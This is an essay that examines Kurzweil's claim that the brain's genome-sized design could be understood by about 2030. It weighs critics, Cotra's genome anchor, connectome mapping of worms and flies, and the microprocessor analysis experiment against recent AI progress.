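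A system needs no human data when a few rules define its whole world. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its code and the rules together are a short description of everything it learned. Most of what people need to know, such as which plants are poisonous or what a neighbour is likely to resent, cannot be worked out from a few rules.

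Children differ from language models most in how few words they need. A child may hear about 100 million by early adolescence, while GLM-5 read about 20 trillion, 200,000 times as many. The gap could come from inborn knowledge, a better learning rule, or richer input, and the amounts of data alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The table also shows that by the age of four a child takes in about as many bytes through the eyes as GLM-5 read in total, but those bytes are highly repetitive, and no one knows how to count the useful part. A child also chooses what to look at and can ask questions.

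### The genome anchor

In a draft report published in 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the size of the human genome to help estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She based her estimates on several biological quantities. One of them, which she called the genome anchor, assumed that the system would have about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, some 750 million.

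This put training in the role of evolution. Evolution tries out a genome by letting an animal live, so the test of each version is long. If a system does as much computation as a brain, which Cotra put at around 10^15 operations a second, and each trial lasts a billion seconds, or about 32 years, then one trial for each of the 750 million numbers takes

10^15 × 10^9 × 7.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^33 operations.

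Cotra gave the genome anchor only a tenth of the weight in her forecast, which also used anchors based on the brain's synapses, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution.

Nobody has built a system that way. Developers kept the hand-written part short, but they trained far more parameters than the anchor assumed, on far shorter trials. GLM-5 has about 1,000 times as many parameters, and training gives immediate feedback on each token it predicts. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or one two-millionth of the anchor's figure. Systems trained with that much computation already do many kinds of skilled work.

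The genome anchor in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI mistakenly equated the genome with a trained system's weights, when its closest counterpart is the training program. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040, and forecasters have since turned from biological quantities to measured trends in what trained systems can do. The anchor's failure doesn't count against Kurzweil's bound, which concerned the length of the brain's design and not the computation needed to find it.

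### Whether evolution supplies trained weights

The comparison with a training program is open to challenge, because an animal's brain at birth may resemble a partly trained network more than an untrained one. In a post from early October 2025, Karpathy argued that animals start with a powerful initialisation from their DNA. A newborn zebra that runs within minutes hasn't learned to by trial and error. AI developers are not going to repeat evolution, so they train on internet documents instead, which he summed up as "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." Later that month, in an interview passage quoted by Simon Willison, he said that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" that imitate people, rather than building animals.

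Patel, who conducted the interview, objected that evolution has to pass everything through three gigabytes of DNA. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel concluded that evolution is more like finding an algorithm for learning within a lifetime than supplying knowledge. Karpathy agreed that DNA contains learning algorithms and thought its compression was miraculous.

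Patel returned to the puzzle in his December conversation with Marblestone. Drawing on Byrnes, Marblestone suggested that evolution gives the cortex an architecture and a way of learning, with little pretraining, and puts most of its detail into reward functions, the rules that determine what an animal finds good or bad. Patel noted that a reward function can be a single line of Python, so a thousand of them would take up little space. Marblestone thought that there are many cell types deep in the brain because each inborn circuit needs cells that recognise one another. He said he didn't know how many letters of DNA this takes.

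Patel's argument from size is weaker than it looks, because experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues show that starting weights can be generated from a far shorter description. The figure of three gigabytes counts a whole byte for each letter of the genome, and the brain's functional share may be only 25 million bytes, which strengthens his point. But if a brain's inborn weights could be compressed a thousandfold, 25 million one-byte numbers could generate 25 billion weights. That would cover only one in 4,000 of the brain's 10^14 connections, but a circuit for running needs far fewer than 25 billion.

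The zebra example doesn't settle the question either, because running may not need trained weights in the cortex. In the 1960s Mark Shik and colleagues disconnected cats' forebrains from the rest of the nervous system. When they stimulated a small area of the midbrain, the cats walked on a treadmill, and stronger stimulation made them trot and gallop. So Karpathy can be right that an animal starts with working circuits even if Byrnes is right that those circuits aren't in the cortex.

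A genome can't contain anything like the learned content of a language model. Engineers can usually compress such a model's weights to a quarter of their size with little loss, but its abilities deteriorate if they compress them much further, because many weights store particular facts that no general rule would regenerate. At fourfold compression, 25 million bytes would hold a model of about 50 million weights, less than a tenth the size of nanochat's.

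## Does a small design mean the brain can be understood within decades?

Even if Kurzweil was right that the brain's innate design fits in 25 million bytes, he needed another premise to conclude that people would understand it by about 2030, because the size of a design is a poor guide to how long it takes to work out.

### Searching for a short program

ewjordan ended the 2010 post with a joke about this. The blogger had just argued that a program as able as the brain would fit in 50 million bytes, and added that finding it should be easy, with "only 2^(400 million) possible algorithms" to choose from. That number has about 120 million digits. A computer that had tested a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang would not yet have got through all the programs that are 15 bytes long.

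Ciphers rely on the difficulty of recovering a short description from its output. A good cipher can stretch a 32-byte key into billions of bytes that look random. Those bytes have a short description, but someone who sees all of them still has to guess the key. The entrant who shrank a file of random-looking numbers to 14 bytes in Ribeiro's compression contest had only 65,536 starting values to try. With a 32-byte starting value, there would have been far too many to try.

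A search with many candidates is not always hard, though. The language model Kimi K2 has a trillion weights. At one byte each, they have 2^(8 trillion) possible settings, vastly more than 2^(400 million), and training still found a good one. Evolution also tested only a tiny share of possible genomes. By one estimate, at most about 10^40 cells have ever lived, so evolution can have tested no more than about 2^133 genomes. Both searches worked because a slightly better candidate gets a slightly better result, which shows where to look next, whereas a nearly correct cipher key doesn't help find the right one.

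Neuroscientists are better placed than someone guessing a key because they can examine working brains, and Kurzweil never proposed guessing the program. A small design helps his case a little, since it limits how many separate principles there can be to discover. But he also needed to show how fast neuroscientists could discover them.

### Kurzweil's seven doublings

In *The Singularity*, an Edge interview from the early 2000s, Kurzweil expected that in about twenty years a thousand dollars' worth of computing would match the brain's 20 million billion calculations a second. He conceded that without the right software this would be just "an extremely fast calculator". He thought the software would come because knowledge of how the brain works was "also growing exponentially".

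His favourite example was the Human Genome Project. By his account, the project had read only 1 per cent of the sequence halfway through its schedule, and at that pace the rest would have taken centuries. But the amount read was doubling every year, so the project was only seven doublings from finishing (2^7 = 128). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his explanation that critics miss this because people "intuitively assume that the current rate of progress will continue".

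The arithmetic is

T = d × log₂(1/f)

where f is the fraction already done, d is the time it takes to double, and T is the time left. For the genome, f was 0.01 and d was one year, so T was about 6.6 years. Anyone could check both numbers, because the project had three billion letters to read and could count how many it had read.

Kurzweil had no such numbers for the brain, as Myers complained. If people knew 1 per cent of what they needed in 2010, and their knowledge doubled every three years, they would finish in 20 years, as Kurzweil predicted. They would need 40 years if they knew a hundredth of 1 per cent, and 60 years if they knew one part in a million. All three forecasts assume the same exponential growth, so that assumption alone can't determine the date.

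Kurzweil did publish one general rate of progress. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his claim that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. That figure follows if the rate doubles every ten years and each decade is counted at its final rate, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. By the same rule, the two decades after 2010 would bring 10 × (2 + 4), or 60, years of progress at the 2010 rate. Myers thought that several decades of research had only scratched the surface, and if he was right, another 60 years' worth might not be enough to understand the brain.

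Kurzweil could reply that information technologies, including brain scanning, improve much faster than technology in general. But Myers had asked about understanding the brain, and understanding does not grow in proportion to the number of neuron images that scanning produces.

On The NESS, Novella thought the genome project was a fair example of exponential progress, but too convenient a one. He wrote that the last tenth of the genome was as hard to read as the first, whereas in other fields each improvement of 1 per cent might be ten times harder than the one before. He called these figures symbolic. If they held and tools doubled in power every year, each step would take about 3.3 years. Progress would then be steady even though the tools improved exponentially, and a hundred steps would take more than three centuries.

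Sequencing the genome fit Novella's description of a hard problem better than he knew. The Human Genome Project announced a finished sequence in 2003 without the last 8 per cent, which was harder to read. If the amount read had kept doubling every year, that part would have taken about six weeks, but it took until 2022.

Novella's example of diminishing returns was speech recognition, Kurzweil's own field. Programs had stopped improving much by 2010, but neural networks soon revived progress, and in 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported a system that matched professional transcribers on a standard test of recorded phone calls. This history supports another of Novella's remarks, that nobody can predict the hurdles and breakthroughs in a single field. That remark counts against pessimistic forecasts as much as against Kurzweil's.

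### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a more developed objection in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they said human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, they argued, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

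They called their main reason the complexity brake. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They wrote that understanding the structure of the brain "is getting harder as we learn more". In a passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they explain that the brain is unlike a computer with billions of identical transistors because evolution shaped each structure to do its own job. If so, neuroscientists who work out one structure learn little about the next.

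Allen and Greaves also denied that discovery follows a smooth curve. In extracts from their article in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe long, slow laboratory work interrupted by flashes of insight and by new theories that make scientists reconsider what they thought was settled. They thought knowing the brain's anatomy would not be enough, just as a complete diagram of a bird's body would not be enough to simulate its flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses the bird example.

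Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he had parodied. He answered the complexity brake by citing the genome's small size and the brain's repeated modules. He answered the point about irregular discovery by comparing technology to a gas. One molecule's path is unpredictable, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable, and he argued that individual projects are likewise erratic while the overall trend is smooth.

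The comparison works for something like the price of computing, which anyone can measure and which depends on thousands of separate projects. It is less convincing for understanding the cortex, which might depend on two or three insights, too few for the irregularities to average out.

The 2023 cell atlases partly support each side. They show a great variety of cell types deep in the brain, which looks very much like the complexity brake, but much less variety in the cortex, the part Kurzweil cared about most.

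The complexity brake matters less if people can copy a brain without understanding it. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. In *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that copying should be possible. He thought it would need far less than a full chemical description, because the brain is a robust system for processing signals. He also expected slow progress in understanding the brain's organisation, so copying seemed more promising to him. Kurzweil was more optimistic about understanding the brain and preferred that route.

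### A worm with 302 neurons

Researchers have already tried to copy and to understand a very small nervous system. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope photographs. The map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which connect cells electrically, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). A list of the connections fits in about 14,000 bytes, and the worm's whole genome is no larger than Kurzweil's estimate for the design of the human brain.

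Forty years after White's map, nobody can simulate everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the neurons to the body. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, signals also pass from the body back to the neurons. Its model of 136 neurons controls 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does, but it does little else.

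Simeon and colleagues tried to predict the worm's brain activity without modelling its cells. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Judging by how fast the errors shrank as the data grew, accurate predictions for two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how each responds to a signal. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the responses of other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without a synapse. The worm makes more than 300 of one type, neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation includes them. As many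 as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age.

*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) tested whether the worm's wiring has any special computing power by itself. The study used the wiring as a fixed network and trained only a small output stage that reads the network's activity. Randomly rewired networks of the same size often did better on the test tasks than the real wiring. The result shows that a map of the wiring alone won't explain what the animal can do, but it doesn't show that the wiring is poor, because worms don't face these tasks.

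The worm is good evidence that a small design can remain poorly understood for decades, but it isn't a clean test, partly because few people worked on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on simulating whole brains. Researchers also could not record most of the worm's neurons at once, and even recent recordings cover only about half. The slow progress is therefore partly due to missing measurements, which better instruments could supply.

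### A chip with 3,510 transistors

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ruled out missing data as an excuse by studying a system they could measure completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its circuits, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors and record each one while the chip ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

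Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by studying animals or people who have lost it, so Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. In nearly half the cases nothing changed, and in nearly as many, all three games failed. In the remaining cases, only one or two games failed. A transistor whose loss stops only *Donkey Kong* performs some elementary step that the other two games don't need, but the usual reasoning would wrongly identify it as the *Donkey Kong* transistor.

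They also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, measured rhythms in the combined activity of whole regions, and calculated which regions seemed to influence others. Each method produced patterns like those in published brain studies, but none revealed how the chip works. Engineers can explain that in terms of an arithmetic unit, a few registers that hold numbers, and a clock that moves instructions through them.

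The chip has fewer than 2,048 separate wires, so naming the three that each transistor joins takes 33 bits. The full list fits in about 14,500 bytes, almost the same as the worm's. These methods could not explain the chip, even with complete data and a design this small.

Neuroscientists can fairly object that brains differ from chips, since brains survive the loss of single neurons and their regions specialise more clearly. The same methods may therefore work better on brains. The experiment also tested existing methods, and people may invent better ones by 2030. But the experiment undermines the idea that more data will automatically bring more understanding, which Kurzweil's exponential argument depends on. It also supports Cannon, because the simulated chip ran the games even though the analysis had failed to explain the chip.

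### Myers's predictions

Myers also predicted in 2010 that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer one unknown protein sequence and have it derive "a complete description of all of its functions". He was right, and nobody could do it by December 2026 either.

Myers was right, but probably by a smaller margin than he expected. He had noted that nobody had solved protein folding, which he called an essential first step. At the end of November 2020, the organisers of a long-running protein-prediction contest announced that AlphaFold 2 had predicted most of the contest's structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments. By 2022, DeepMind had published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. A later version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins attach to one another and to DNA.

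A protein's structure does not reveal all its functions. For RHEB, one of Myers's examples, AlphaFold can show a molecule shaped like a switch, and if a biologist suggests the right partner, it may show how the two fit together. But it can't show from the sequence alone that RHEB makes a well-fed cell grow, or that overactive forms cause intellectual disability. Myers also set a very high bar with the words "complete" and "all", which decades of experiments have not met for RHEB or FABP7 either.

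AlphaGenome, which DeepMind released in 2025, addresses the conditional logic that Myers emphasised. It takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts how active its genes will be in different kinds of cell, where proteins will attach, and how a mutation would change the result. DeepMind trained it on data from experiments on existing cells. Nobody can use it to work out how an embryo makes those cells, which was Myers's main point about development.

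Myers also guaranteed that by 2020 biologists would not have an experimentally derived, quantitative summary of everything each protein in the brain does. They did not have one by then, and they are still not close. These predictions have little bearing on Kurzweil's position, because he did not plan to derive the brain from its genome.

Myers's last prediction was that the media would stay interested in Kurzweil however ridiculous his claims became. Journalists still write about him, but partly because his AI forecasts now look much less ridiculous than they did in 2010.

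### Kurzweil's prediction about the brain

A commenter on Myers's second post cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who thought it possible to simulate a whole human brain within ten years. Markram had founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005. The project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex in 2015, and ended in December 2024. The Human Brain Project, which Markram led at first, ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about 600 million euros. After hundreds of neuroscientists protested about its aims in 2014, it turned to building brain atlases and shared computing services. Neither project simulated a human brain. Both tried to build a brain from the bottom up, which Kurzweil said he was not proposing, so their outcome counts more against Markram's forecast than Kurzweil's.

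Researchers who map brains have made more progress. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes the first complete map of an adult fly's brain and reports that people spent 33 years of combined labour correcting the computer's tracing of its neurons. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons, appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. It took ten years, with 44 years of combined labour on corrections, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026).

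By those figures, the people who corrected the first map averaged about 4,200 neurons a year each, and those who corrected the male map averaged about 3,800. The comparison is rough because the male map includes the nerve cord, but it shows no sign of exponential growth in the number of neurons one person can correct in a year.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the total cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. That is a little over seven halvings in about forty years, whereas the genome project took seven years for the same number of doublings. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. If the cost keeps halving every five years or so, it will take about 70 years to fall to a billion dollars. Newer AI tools for tracing neurons make far fewer mistakes and could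 speed this up considerably.

The table shows how far researchers have got with each animal, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues' survey.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of the wiring | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete | About half |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Images complete, tracing under way | About 80 per cent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in the female brain, 166,700 in the male brain and nerve cord | Complete | Tens of thousands |
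| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain | Small samples from patients |

By Kurzweil's arithmetic, the map of the human brain is about 20 doublings from complete. To finish by the end of 2030, researchers would have to double the mapped portion every ten weeks. Kurzweil could reply that he never needed a complete map, only enough of one to learn the brain's principles.

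The fly shows how much people can do with a complete map. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated every neuron in the fly's brain with the same simple formula, in which a neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when they reach a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses in the map by a single constant, which they chose by trial and error. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, neurons that the fly uses to feed also became active. This is a remarkable result for such a crude model, and it supports the view that much of a fly's behaviour is in its wiring.

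In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simulation of the fly brain's 139,255 neurons to a virtual body that walks and grooms itself. The simulation can't form memories because its connections never change, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). After the male map came out, hobbyists connected it to the games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a simulation of all 166,700 neurons runs on a home computer's graphics card, somewhat faster than a real fly's brain, and drives a small walking machine.

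Lifelike movement in demonstrations like these is weak evidence that a simulation works as the animal does. Mineault looked for the source code of the popular ones and found that most do not run a full loop from the fly's senses to its movements. Some train a flexible program on top of the map until the result looks right, which makes the map "beside the point". In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues connected the roundworm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked very realistically, even though roundworms have no legs.

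Kurzweil predicted that people would understand the brain's basic principles of operation. Novella had warned that this was vague enough to let him "declare victory at any point along the way", and that one could say people already understood the basic functions in 2010. A stricter test, based on Kurzweil's own aim, is whether people know the principles well enough to build them in another medium. Neuroscientists understand some circuits well enough to program them. Mineault describes one such circuit, a ring of neurons in the fly's brain that works as a compass, in which the active spot moves around the ring as the fly turns. Neuroscientists have no comparable account of the human cortex, and nothing in the record up to December 2026 suggests that they will have one by 2030.

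AI could still change this. A graduate student at Georgia Tech put the male fly's nervous system into *Minecraft* within two days, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If AI systems can also design experiments and interpret the results, neuroscience could advance much faster in the next four years than it did in the last sixteen. Kurzweil would then have been right about the date, although he expected understanding the brain to come first and to show people how to build such systems.

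### Artificial intelligence by another route

Kurzweil's forecast for machines has held up much better than his forecast for the brain. Kurzweil (2005) wrote in *So what is the singularity?* that machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter of a century, or by 2030. Many experts thought this absurd. By late 2026, AI systems could write large programs, answer difficult questions in most academic subjects and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They still fall short of people in some ways, but few specialists now think 2030 is a ridiculous date.

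Hardly any of this progress came from reverse-engineering the brain. A report by Econlib (2005) quotes Kurzweil's expectation that a full understanding of the brain's methods would "expand the toolkit" for building AI. But the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was introduced in 2017 by Google researchers who wanted better machine translation. The field does owe something to neuroscience. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the artificial neuron in 1943 as a simplified version of a real neuron, and in 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognition network on Hubel and Wiesel's findings about the visual cortex. But these ideas are decades old and much cruder than what Kurzweil hoped to learn from brain scans.

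Developers made their progress in AI by letting machines learn from text. This does not contradict Kurzweil, who said in 2010 that reverse-engineering the brain was not strictly necessary for AI. But it makes his argument from the genome look less important, because that argument was meant to show that people could soon learn from the brain how to build intelligent machines.

Allen and Greaves had ruled this out in their 2011 article, writing that people could not create the software that would start the singularity without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition." No singularity has happened, so they may yet be right about the date. But AI has advanced without the progress in brain science that they thought it required.

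Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware, which he thought was the least controversial part of his forecast. A leading graphics card for home computers cost about $2,000 at its 2025 release and does roughly 10^14 calculations a second at ordinary precision. A thousand dollars therefore buys several hundred times less computing power than the 20 million billion calculations a second he had expected by the early 2020s. Developers got the computing power they needed by spending far more than a thousand dollars.

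The new systems are also another case of a small design that people can't fully explain. Anyone can read the 330,000 characters of Karpathy's code for training a chatbot and inspect every weight it produces. Researchers can record every artificial neuron in such a network, alter any of them, and rerun the same input as often as they like, none of which is possible with a living brain. They have explained some of what the networks do, such as how a model completes a repeated phrase or adds small numbers, but nobody can yet fully explain how even a modest language model arrives at its answers.
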